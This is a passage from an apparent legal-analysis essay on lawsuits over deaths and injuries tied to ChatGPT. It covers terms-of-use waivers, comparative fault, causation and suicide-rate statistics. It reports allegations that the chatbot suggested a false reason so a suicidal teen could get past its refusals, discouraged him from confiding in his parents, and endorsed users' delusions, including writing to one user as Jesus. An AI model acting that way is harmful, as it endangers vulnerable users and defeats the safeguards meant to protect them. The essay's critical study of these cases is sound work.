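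Negligence is different, because California enforces some waivers of ordinary negligence, such as those gyms ask members to sign. But Section 1668 of the Civil Code voids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. OpenAI's clause also seems to be largely about accuracy, and agreeing not to use ChatGPT as your only source of facts is very different from accepting the risk that it will encourage your suicide.

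Even a sound contract argument can be unwise to make. Emory Parker, a lawyer whom Tangermann quotes, compared OpenAI's position to Disney's attempt to use the terms of a free streaming trial against a man whose wife had died.

OpenAI could use the terms as evidence that Adam was partly at fault. But the jury instruction on comparative fault requires negligence, and breaking a rule is not by itself negligent. Jurors also have to compare Adam with a reasonably careful child of the same age and experience, who would probably not have read the terms.

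The distinction between carelessness and rule-breaking matters because the company writes the rules. Under a ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm, nearly everyone who dies after planning a suicide with it has broken the rules. In *Daly*, the court rejected the worry that comparative fault would weaken companies' incentive to make safe products, partly because many injured users would be blameless and recover full damages. That reasoning doesn't work if a company can write a rule that almost every injured user will have broken.

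### How shared fault changes the award

Suppose a jury finds $2 million in economic damages, such as lost financial support, and $8 million in non-economic damages, such as the loss of a child's companionship. It assigns 60% of the fault to the chatbot company, 30% to the user who died and 10% to others.

The user's 30% comes off both kinds of damages. Under Proposition 51, now Section 1431.2 of California's Civil Code, a defendant's liability for non-economic damages is "several only", as Ezel puts it, so each defendant pays just its own share. For economic damages, the older rule of joint liability still applies, so the family can collect everything that remains from any one defendant.

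| | Economic | Non-economic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages the jury finds | $2.0 million | $8.0 million | $10.0 million |
| After removing the user's 30% | $1.4 million | $5.6 million | $7.0 million |
| What the company owes | $1.4 million | $4.8 million | $6.2 million |
| What the others owe in addition | Nothing | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |

The family recovers $6.2 million from the company and up to $7 million in total if the others can pay. The $1.4 million the company pays in economic damages includes the others' $200,000 share, which it could try to recover from them. If the company instead proved that an unforeseeable misuse was the sole cause of the harm, the family would get nothing on its strict liability claim.

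The company gains more by blaming the user than by blaming anyone else. Moving ten points of fault from the company to the user saves the company $1 million. Moving them to other parties saves it $800,000, because it still has to cover those parties' share of the economic damages.

It is unclear whom OpenAI would count among the others in the Raine case. It may blame some of the people Adam trusted, since it argues that he had reached out to them. If the parents, who are suing, bore the 10% of fault, it would probably reduce their economic award too, to $1.2 million, and leave them with $6 million in total.

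In *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that people who commit intentional wrongs cannot use Proposition 51 to reduce what they owe. The Raines now allege intentional misconduct, but their seven claims are for strict liability, negligence, unfair competition, wrongful death and survival (a claim that Adam could have brought himself). None is plainly a claim for an intentional wrong, so this exception to Proposition 51 probably would not help them.

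A jury that assigns 30% of the fault to a chatbot user will be judging what seems fair, not measuring how much of the death the user caused. Critics of comparative fault in *Daly* objected that jurors cannot compare a person's carelessness with a defect in a machine. The court partly agreed, and said that "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" might be a better name than comparative fault where a user sues only the manufacturer. It still trusted jurors to divide the loss fairly, partly because courts had long done so when sailors sued over unseaworthy ships.

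### The Soelberg killings

The misuse defence applies differently when the victim never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o before he killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that people close to him were watching him and trying to kill him.

Adams accepted no terms of use and bypassed no safeguard, so the fault of her son, Soelberg, is not attributed to her. California lets people other than the user sue over a defective product. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability*, OpenAI would have to treat Soelberg as a third person who shares the blame. If California's rules apply to deaths in Connecticut, his 30% share of the fault in the example would no longer reduce the economic damages. OpenAI would owe Adams's side $2 million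 in economic damages and $4.8 million in noneconomic damages, or $6.8 million in total, compared with $6.2 million in a suit over the user's own death.

A jury would probably assign Soelberg much more than 30% of the fault, because he killed his mother. If it assigned him 80% and OpenAI 20%, OpenAI would owe $3.6 million for Adams's death. If the jury in a suit over Soelberg's own death chose the same percentages, OpenAI would owe only $2 million for his. So OpenAI can still reduce what it owes for Adams's death by blaming Soelberg, but by less than it could in a suit over his.

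OpenAI may also have little misuse to prove. The published accounts of the two complaints do not describe Soelberg tricking ChatGPT into anything. First County Bank, which is suing for Adams's estate, alleges that the chatbot "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking", according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Telling a chatbot that you are afraid of your neighbours breaks no obvious rule. Warnings in the terms would not help OpenAI much, because only Soelberg could have read them.

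OpenAI's stronger arguments in the Adams case concern foreseeability and causation. A company that expects some users to harm themselves does not necessarily expect one to kill somebody else. Judge Seeborg made a similar point about the duty to warn when he ruled on the federal suit that Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, filed in December 2025. He wrote that the duty depends on the risks OpenAI knew or should have known about, and that Soelberg's violence towards himself may not have been the same risk as his violence towards his mother.

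OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court step aside for a very similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused in April 2026 and criticised OpenAI for suggesting that federal courts must defer to parallel state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

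The ruling does not decide whether Soelberg misused ChatGPT, but it means two juries may now hear about the same conversations and the same day, one treating Soelberg as a third party and the other as the injured user. They could reasonably give him different shares of the blame, because he may bear more responsibility for his mother's death than for his own.

### What a bypass shows about the model

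Both sides in the Raine case seem to agree that Adam got past ChatGPT's warnings. OpenAI treats that as his misconduct. His parents say he did it easily and treat the ease as part of the defect.

A bypass shows that a safeguard has a limit, which is true of every safeguard. How much it reveals about ordinary use depends on how much effort it took and how many people in distress do the same thing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in crisis, each asks a chatbot for dangerous information and gets a refusal. The number who then get the information is:

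1,000 × share who try the bypass × share of those who succeed

| Bypass | Share who try it | Share who succeed | People who get the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again in other words or for another stated reason | 40% | 50% | 200 |
| Copying a technical trick from a forum | 1% | 80% | 8 |
| Spending hours on an expert attack | 0.1% | 100% | 1 |

The expert attack always works in this example, but it matters least to people in distress. Its success means the model can still produce the information, which matters if the concern is a determined criminal. The crude bypass fails half the time but reaches 200 people. If Adam's method was closer to the first row, calling it "circumvention" makes it sound more unusual than it was.

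The 40% is invented, but a high figure would not be surprising. People who feel suicidal often hide it from their doctors and families, so they may well hide it from a chatbot. A safeguard that works only when users are honest about their intentions will miss many of the people it is meant to protect. A toddler who opens a childproof bottle is not said to have misused it, and regulators test such packages by having children try to open them and counting how many succeed.

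OpenAI could estimate the real share from its own records by reading the next few messages from users who received a refusal after a self-harm flag. Outside researchers can test how often a new wording succeeds, but they can't find out how many distressed users try one.

It also matters whether the user or the model came up with the bypass. A user who invents a false reason for his request has contributed to the bypass, and his success is weaker evidence of what happens to other people. If the model suggests the false reason, as the Raines allege, the bypass takes almost no effort, and other users who get the same refusal may get the same suggestion. Asking what a request is for can be sensible, because many people have an innocent reason to ask about a dangerous subject. But the Raines allege specifically that ChatGPT accepted a new reason from a boy who had already told it he was thinking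 about suicide.

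## Testing the vulnerability defence

In a vulnerability defence, the company argues that the harm came from the user's existing condition or circumstances and not from the product. It can argue this even if the user broke no rules and bypassed no safeguards. The argument is usually about causation, namely that the same person would have come to the same harm with a better chatbot or with none.

### What OpenAI says about Adam Raine

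OpenAI's account of Adam's history comes largely from Adam. In its answer to the lawsuit, quoted by Carrier Management (2025), the company says he told ChatGPT that he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm", including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. He also said that people had ignored his cries for help. In the same answer, OpenAI blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", according to 1001rss.

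The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that ChatGPT had steered Adam away from telling his parents and that OpenAI has no explanation for the last hours of his life (Stocktwits, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). In that reply, he disputes what OpenAI concludes from Adam's history but not the history itself.

If the history is accurate, ChatGPT did not give a healthy boy the idea of suicide. But the Raines don't need to show that it did, because they argue that ChatGPT made an existing danger worse. A jury would also want evidence beyond Adam's own account, since depressed people can misjudge how long they have felt that way. Medical records or friends might confirm or correct his account.

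The history is awkward for OpenAI because the company learned of it from its own product's log, so the information was there before Adam died. If his distress was obvious to the people around him, it should have been at least as obvious from the hundreds of messages a day he sent the chatbot. The date he disclosed the history matters, because a disclosure in December 2024 would have left four months to respond differently, while one on the last night would have left almost no time.

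ChatGPT may also have contributed to the "failure of others". If it told Adam that he was wise not to open up to his mother, as his family alleges, OpenAI can hardly treat her failure to respond as a separate cause.

### A boy with no history and a man with a diagnosis

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, describe a very different user. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for homework, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. The family says that over the next three months ChatGPT moved him on to Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism. In the early hours of 30 March he asked it about ending his life. He died 23 days later, and his parents say that OpenAI never alerted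 them.

The family also says that a police investigation found no mental illness or family conflict and identified the philosophical conversations as a contributing factor. That would be useful evidence because the police have no stake in the lawsuit, but they have no special way of telling what a chatbot added to a boy's state of mind. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) adds that ChatGPT led Mathias into these conversations "unprompted", which is hard to reconcile with his opening question about Stoicism. Both accounts could be right if ChatGPT turned the conversations towards nihilism, and the log should show whether it did.

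The lack of a psychiatric history is weaker evidence against the vulnerability defence than it may seem. In 2018 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that 54% of people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition. Such suicides are therefore common even without a chatbot, and many of these people presumably had a condition that nobody had noticed.

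OpenAI can't easily dismiss Mathias's case as a problem with an old model. It withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026, so unless Mathias had some other way to reach that model, he was using a newer one by 30 March.

Michael Lines is the man with bipolar disorder who sued in July. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) says he was diagnosed in 2024, told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication several times, and left on the memory feature, which saved what he said. On 1 March 2025 he told GPT-4o he believed he was the "son of man". It suggested he might have a spiritual calling, and by 21 March it was writing to him as Jesus. He attempted suicide at the end of the month and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

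Lines's lawyers allege that he was stable and managed his disorder until March 2025, and that he had never before had such an intense episode or any suicidal thoughts. But the same complaint describes a manic episode on 10 February, when Lines had an altercation with airline staff and his flight diverted to Denver. The earliest ChatGPT reply it quotes that endorses a delusion came almost three weeks later. His questions had turned religious before the flight, and the lawyers say that ChatGPT's long answers encouraged this, but they quote nothing from that period to prove it. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the mania shaped the conversations more than the reverse.

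The exchanges in which Lines had doubts help his case more. On 1 March he worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion", and GPT-4o told him that doubt was part of the journey. On 22 March he accused it of "GPT manipulation", and it tried to convince him that it was real. Someone who can still ask whether he is deluded may listen to the answer, so it is easier to believe that a better reply would have helped Lines than if he had been certain throughout.

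### Would it have happened anyway?

California juries decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The state's standard instruction defines this as something that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause. The instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, which is the traditional "but-for" test. (Courts make an exception where two causes were each enough alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.)

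A user's depression and a chatbot's replies can both pass this test. But a jury can't assign a percentage of fault to the depression, as it could to carelessness, because illness isn't negligence.

The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the parties will want different comparisons. OpenAI would probably prefer a comparison in which the user had no chatbot and found the same information or bleak ideas elsewhere. A family that alleges a missing safeguard is asking what would have happened if the same user had talked to the same chatbot with that safeguard. The answer can vary between alleged faults even within one case, and the Lines complaint contains at least three such faults.

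| Alleged fault | Better response | What it might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o endorsed his delusion in early March | Take his doubts seriously and urge him to call his doctor | Some of the decline, and perhaps the attempt |
| It wrote to him as Jesus | State plainly that it was software | His belief that God was calling him |
| It offered only support after he indicated that he had begun the attempt | Urge him to call emergency services | Some of the injury, but not the attempt |

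The causal argument is simplest for the third fault. Lines lay unconscious for hours before a medical team found him, and earlier treatment might well have reduced his injuries. But this fault can't explain why he attempted suicide, because the attempt had already begun. A jury that found only this fault should award less than one that blamed GPT-4o for the whole episode.

The risk-factor argument, roughly that a boy with years of suicidal thoughts would probably have died anyway, overstates what Adam's history predicts. Even among people with suicidal thoughts, death by suicide in a given year is unlikely. The CDC estimates that 13.2 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2022, while about 49,000 people of all ages died by it, or about one death for every 270 adults with such thoughts.

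The Raines can't infer from this that ChatGPT must have caused Adam's death. Nearly all of those deaths happened before ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. Each of these earlier deaths was also improbable beforehand, and each had other causes. Judging whether the chatbot caused a death requires comparing the risk with it to the risk without it, and nobody has measured that difference for people like Adam.

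Adam's own messages may be better evidence about him than any average. If the family's account of the 27 March exchange is accurate, he still wanted someone to stop him 15 days before he died, and ChatGPT discouraged the one step that might have led a parent to intervene.

### Can a suicide be a superseding cause?

Even if a family passes the but-for test, the company can argue that the suicide was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so independent of the company's conduct that it ends the company's liability. Courts traditionally treated suicide this way because the person chose it.

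The leading California case, *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), concerned a man who killed himself after the defendants had allegedly threatened and humiliated him on purpose. The Court of Appeal distinguished between intentional and negligent wrongs. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable for the suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in it, whether or not the victim could control what he did. A negligent defendant is liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood the act and could have refrained, the suicide is an independent event and the defendant is not liable.

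The rule has an odd effect on the chatbot cases, because it can favour the users who were most ill.

- Lines has the easiest argument. He allegedly believed that he was talking to God, so a jury could well find that he did not understand what he was doing or could not control it. (He survived, but OpenAI could make the same argument about his injuries.)
- The Habibs' claim that Mathias had no mental illness helps them with the but-for test and hurts them here. If ChatGPT persuaded a healthy boy by philosophical argument, OpenAI can say that he made a considered decision, which is what *Tate* treats as independent.
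- The Raines rely on a log that allegedly shows ChatGPT helping Adam to plan, and planning is some evidence of control.

The federal Ninth Circuit reasoned this way in *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), a suit over a 14-year-old who killed himself after a school official threatened him with punishment. It rejected the family's negligence claim, partly because the boy's suicide note suggested he understood what he was doing. OpenAI could use the farewell letters in the Raine case the same way, although ChatGPT allegedly offered to write one of them.

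Families can argue that a teenager who plans his death over weeks may still be unable to resist the impulse. They can also argue that suicide was the danger the missing safeguard was meant to prevent. A hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient unsupervised cannot escape liability by pointing out that he killed himself, and a safeguard against suicide would be legally pointless if every suicide excused its absence. A third answer is that *Tate* dealt with intentional and negligent wrongs, so it is unclear how far its rule applies to strict liability. What *Tate* says about intentional wrongs is less likely to help families, because nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted to distress a user.

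OpenAI's other precedent is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, who was 24, killed himself after pastors at his church had counselled him, and his parents sued because the pastors had not referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to prevent his suicide. It recognised such a duty in special relationships, such as a hospital's with its patient, but worried that extending it further would discourage people from offering informal help.

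*Nally* concerns duty rather than causation, but it fits part of OpenAI's position well. ChatGPT is not a hospital, and many users value it as an informal listener. If the Raines complained only that it failed to send Adam to a doctor, *Nally* would be a strong precedent for dismissal. But they also allege that ChatGPT gave him dangerous information and encouraged secrecy, and the pastors in *Nally* did nothing comparable. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway avoided a similar obstacle under Florida law by asking whether the company had created the risk, rather than whether it had a duty to rescue.

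A recent California statute cited by Tech Justice Law, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, also bars a company that developed an AI from defending itself by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't present ChatGPT's unexpected replies as a superseding cause, though it can still blame the user's illness.

### Fragile victims and rare allergies

Two rules deal with people who are unusually easy to hurt, and they seem to give opposite answers.

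The susceptible-victim rule makes a defendant liable for the full injury he caused, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable to it. If a careless driver gives someone a slight knock that would have bruised most people, but this victim has brittle bones and breaks a hip, the driver pays for the broken hip. Under California's standard instruction, jurors must award full compensation even if a normally healthy person would not have suffered a similar injury. Another instruction limits the award where the victim already had the condition, so that the defendant pays only for making it worse. A long illness can also reduce damages for a death, because jurors may consider the person's health when they estimate how long he would have lived.

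Product law has been less protective of people with rare allergies. The traditional rule, set out in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, requires a seller to warn of an ingredient if a "substantial number" of people are allergic to it and would not expect to find it in the product. A seller does not have to warn that strawberry jam contains strawberries, and usually does not have to protect a buyer who has an extremely rare reaction to an otherwise harmless ingredient.

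The two rules are compatible because they apply at different stages of a case. The allergy rule helps decide whether the company did anything wrong. The susceptible-victim rule applies only once the company is liable, and concerns how much of the injury it must pay for. If a chatbot company cites the allergy rule to argue that its product was not defective, a family that responds with the susceptible-victim rule is assuming that the company is liable, which is the point in dispute.

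The rules produce the most different results when the vulnerable group is small and the company knows about it. Suppose a kind of reply is harmless to 999 users in 1,000 and dangerous to the other one. The company owes that user full compensation if the court finds the design defective, but nothing if the court decides that rarity alone makes the design acceptable.

Courts consider more than the number of people who are vulnerable to a product. In *Wright v. Carter Products* (1957), a deodorant maker had received 373 complaints of skin irritation after selling about 82 million jars, or one complaint for every 220,000 jars. The trial judge thought this too few to require a warning. The federal Second Circuit sent the case back, reasoning that a company may owe a warning even to a very small group if it knows that its product will seriously injure them. Under the newer Restatement (Third),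 too, the group need not be as large when the reaction is very serious. In *Green v. Smith & Nephew* (2001), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a verdict that latex gloves were defective, although most people could wear them safely. Low-protein gloves, which were less likely to cause the allergy, were feasible.

These cases favour chatbot users in several ways. Death is the most severe reaction possible. An allergic buyer can read a label and choose another deodorant, but a warning about mania is of little use to someone who is manic and believes he is Jesus. A deodorant also can't detect which buyers are allergic, whereas Lines says that he told ChatGPT his diagnosis and that it kept a record. A company with that information can take precautions for the people who need them and leave the product almost unchanged for everyone else, so it has less reason to call the precautions too costly.

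How much OpenAI knew is harder to establish. The Lines complaint cites the company's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and puts this at about 800,000 people. At 800 million users it is 560,000, which is still a very large group to overlook. But OpenAI published the estimate in October 2025, seven months after Lines's attempt, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew in March. Research that OpenAI published on 21 March 2025, about a week before the attempt, is better evidence. The complaint says this research found that people who used ChatGPT for emotional expression tended to be lonelier, especially if they were prone to attachment. That put OpenAI on notice that some users might be more susceptible than others, though the research did not concern mania.

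OpenAI could object that special treatment has drawbacks. About 3% of American adults have bipolar disorder, according to the complaint, and most of them presumably don't want advice about their medication whenever they ask about the Bible. Lines's lawyers also argue that California law entitles people with disabilities to full and equal service, which is hard to reconcile with giving them a more restricted chatbot. A narrower trigger, such as a stated diagnosis combined with weeks of claims to be Jesus, would avoid most of this problem. It would apply to very few users, and Lines would have been one of them.

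### How vulnerability and causation can both be high

Showing that most of the people who died were already vulnerable does not clear a company's chatbot. For example, suppose a million people use a chatbot, and 50,000 of them are vulnerable. Over some period, the chatbot raises the risk of suicide from 1% to 3% among vulnerable users and from 0.01% to 0.03% among everyone else. These risks are far higher than any realistic estimate, to keep the arithmetic simple.

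| | Vulnerable users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Deaths without the chatbot | 500 | 95 |
| Deaths with the chatbot | 1,500 | 285 |
| Excess deaths | 1,000 | 190 |
| Excess as a share of deaths with the chatbot | Two thirds | Two thirds |

The share in the last row is:

(risk with the chatbot − risk without it) ÷ risk with the chatbot

This is (3 − 1) ÷ 3 for vulnerable users and (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ 0.03 for the others, which is two thirds in both cases.

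The company could truthfully report that 84% of the users who died (1,500 of 1,785) were already vulnerable. Yet two thirds of those deaths were in excess of the number expected without the chatbot. In this example, the chatbot tripled the number of deaths in both groups, while vulnerability accounts for the difference in risk between them. The chatbot also did more harm to the vulnerable group in absolute terms, with 200 extra deaths per 10,000 users compared with two per 10,000 among the others.

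The example assumes that the chatbot caused the difference in risk. That would be the hardest thing to prove with real data, because people may turn to a chatbot when their condition is getting worse. If heavy users already had a 3% risk before they used the chatbot, comparing them with light users at 1% would show a threefold difference that the chatbot did not cause. OpenAI's research on loneliness has the same problem, since lonely people may seek out ChatGPT, which may also make people lonelier.

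The size of the increase matters in court because a civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not. Applying California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a suit alleging that a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a statistical study can support that conclusion by itself only if the risk more than doubles. The tripling in the example is enough. If the chatbot instead raised the vulnerable group's risk from 1% to 1.5%, there would be 750 deaths, 250 of them excess. On the statistics alone, each family could show only a one-in-three probability that the chatbot led to the death, so all of them could lose even though it had led to 250 deaths.

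Even if the two-thirds figure were reliable, it would be an average for the group and could not settle one person's case. Some of the 1,500 might have died whatever the chatbot wrote, while others would have been safe without it. A user who attempted suicide shortly before he first opened the app is probably closer to the first group, and one who was planning a holiday until the chatbot endorsed his delusion is closer to the second. A user's chat log and medical records might show which group he is closer to.

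The average can also understate the harm if the chatbot helps some people. If it saves 200 of the 500 vulnerable users who would otherwise have died, the other 300 still die. For the total to reach 1,500, the chatbot must then lead to 1,200 further deaths, so 80% of the deaths are attributable to it instead of two thirds. When a court weighs the benefits and risks of the design, OpenAI is entitled to credit for the people ChatGPT comforted, but this benefit does not make it less likely that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death.

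### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

No jury has yet decided a chatbot case of this kind. The nearest test is *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a young woman who began using Instagram and YouTube as a child blamed the platforms for addicting her and harming her mental health. Meta raised a vulnerability defence, arguing that she had faced serious difficulties before she used social media.

The jury found both companies negligent on 25 March 2026 and awarded K.G.M. $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. To award damages for negligence in California, jurors must find that the negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. The state's model verdict form lists this as a separate question, after negligence. The jury could therefore accept that K.G.M. had other troubles and still find for her, as long as it thought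 the platforms had contributed more than trivially to her harm.

On 9 June the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. A commentary on Mondaq quotes her finding of substantial evidence that the plaintiff "was harmed by the design features of Instagram", whatever content she saw there. A judge considering such a motion decides whether the evidence was enough to support the verdict, so the ruling doesn't show that she would have reached it herself. Meta says it expects to win on appeal, mainly on free speech and Section 230 grounds, so a reversal might have no bearing on causation.

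The verdict shows that a jury can hear about a plaintiff's earlier troubles and still hold the company liable. But it is a weaker model for the chatbot suits against OpenAI than the Stanford article suggests. K.G.M. survived and complained of harm that built up over years. A jury in the Raine case would have to connect ChatGPT to one deliberate act, and OpenAI could argue that the act was a superseding cause.

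In other ways, the chatbot plaintiffs have better evidence than social media plaintiffs. Endless scrolling affects a user gradually, so her depression can't be traced to a single swipe. A chatbot log can show what a user wrote, how the chatbot replied and what he did within the hour. As the commentary on Mondaq points out, chatbots also generate their own responses and adapt to the user, whereas social media mostly carries other people's posts.

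That advantage could disappear if the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases instructs jurors as the judge did in *K.G.M.* That judge repeatedly told jurors not to hold the companies liable for activities that Section 230 protects, and she relied on the difference between design and content. K.G.M.'s lawyers did not need the content because they blamed features such as infinite scroll. The Raines' best evidence that ChatGPT changed what Adam did is the text of its replies. A jury that had to ignore those replies would have only his history and a list of missing safeguards to consider.

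## Comparing across users: what a low overall rate shows

Chatbot companies can truthfully say that almost none of their users come to harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". Both statements are about the overall rate, which is how often something happens among all users or conversations. A family's case usually depends on the conditional rate, which is how often the chatbot fails when a triggering situation arises, such as a user being in crisis. The conditional rate can be hundreds of times the overall rate.

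### Two models that harm the same number of people

Suppose two chatbots each have a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are in a suicidal crisis. For simplicity, each user has one conversation and every failure harms the user. Model A fails in 10% of conversations with people in crisis and never fails anyone else. Model B fails 0.015% of all its users at random.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
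| Failures among 1,500 users in crisis | 150 | About 0.2 |
| Failures among 998,500 other users | 0 | About 149.8 |
| Overall rate | 0.015% | 0.015% |
| Conditional rate for users in crisis | 10% | 0.015% |

Each model harms 150 people, but a person in crisis is about 670 times as likely to get a harmful reply from Model A as from the other model. Model A has a strong disposition to give such people harmful replies, and its overall rate is low only because few of its users are in crisis.

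The user's vulnerability and the model's design together explain Model A's failures. Model A tends to fail users in crisis, and a user's crisis reveals that tendency, just as a fall reveals that a glass is fragile. If the company proved that all 150 victims were already in crisis, that would be exactly the pattern Model A produces. Under Model B, only about one victim in 670 would be in crisis, so the same proof would be strong evidence against Model B.

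A list of dead users with troubled histories would not prove that the chatbot was like Model A, because the list would fit Models C and D equally well. Model C might flatter users in 10% of all conversations but harm only people in crisis. All of its victims would be vulnerable too, although its fault is general and testers could find it in everyday conversations. Model D might never fail, and some of its users in crisis would still die.

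The overall rate also depends on who else uses the product. If Model A's maker signed up another million people who only wanted help with coding, the model's overall rate would halve to 0.0075%. The model would be no safer, and the same 150 people would be harmed. The overall rate is still useful for estimating a product's total harm, which a jury has to weigh against the product's benefits.

### How many users would die anyway

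Plaintiffs can make the opposite mistake by treating deaths among users as evidence against the chatbot. The US suicide rate was 13.7 per 100,000 people in 2024, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*, an analysis by a health policy organisation. Garnett and Zehner (2025), in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*, give 14.1 for 2023. Both figures adjust for age. The plaintiffs' petition, attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order, says that ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States as of August 2025. At about 14 deaths per 100,000, the expected number of suicides among them is:

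67,700,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 9,500 a year

That is about 26 a day, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. The true number could be somewhat lower, because CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* reports the highest rates among people aged 80 and over, who probably use ChatGPT less than younger adults do. It could also be somewhat higher, because more people use ChatGPT at some point in a year than in any one week. No reasonable correction brings the figure near a dozen, so a dozen lawsuits cannot establish causation by number alone, and neither could the 50 or more that plaintiffs' lawyers expect.

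If 5% of the 9,500 people wrote to ChatGPT about suicide in the weeks before they died, about 475 families a year could find a disturbing chat log, even if every reply from ChatGPT was faultless.

Lawsuit counts may also miss deaths to which a chatbot contributed. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Her parents had not known how ill she was, and her human therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Her parents chose not to sue. Other families may never look for such conversations. Lawsuit counts also leave out any cases in which a chatbot talked someone out of suicide.

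A company cannot use the national figures to show that its chatbot is safe, either. KFF counts 49,476 suicides in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and CDC counts 48,824 in 2024. If chatbots had led to 300 of the 2024 deaths, those would be 0.6% of the total and less than half the size of the fall since 2022. KFF suggests other reasons for the fall, including the 988 crisis line and distance from the pandemic. So many suicides are expected each year that they can hide a real effect of chatbots or make one appear where none exists.

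### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. One person can appear in several rows, so the percentages can't be added to get a total.

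OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside experts review them, and used them to estimate how common each kind was in real use. It calls the results initial estimates that may change materially and admits that its system flags some harmless conversations. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, a third of the 0.15% of users flagged would be false alarms. The system would also miss people who hide their intentions.

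OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. NPR multiplied that number by 0.15%, OpenAI's October estimate, and got about 1.35 million people a week. NPR was still using that estimate in August 2026, which suggests OpenAI had not released a newer one.

ChatGPT did not necessarily make these people suicidal. CDC estimates that 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024 and that 4.6 million, or a little under 2% of adults, planned an attempt. These yearly figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15%. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly share of ChatGPT users would also be 0.15%, but if they were different people every week, it would be 7.8% (52 × 0.15%). The CDC figure for planning falls between the two, so we can't tell from OpenAI's estimate whether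 its users are more suicidal than other people.

The low overall rate also doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails these users. OpenAI estimates that replies about suicide and self-harm that did not fully comply with its rules became 65% less common after it improved GPT-5 and added safeguards. But it does not give the starting level, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. "Not fully compliant" also covers anything from a clumsy referral to dangerous help. If ChatGPT gave a harmful reply to 1% of the 1.35 million, that would be 13,500 people a week.

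In OpenAI's own tests, the improved GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The remaining 9% doesn't measure how often the model fails real users who discuss these subjects, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a conditional rate. The study was led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and covers 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", its potential to give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values.

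Severe "reality distortion", the study's most serious category for false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The study was not about suicide, but this category includes confirming a user's delusions, which several plaintiffs allege ChatGPT did. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

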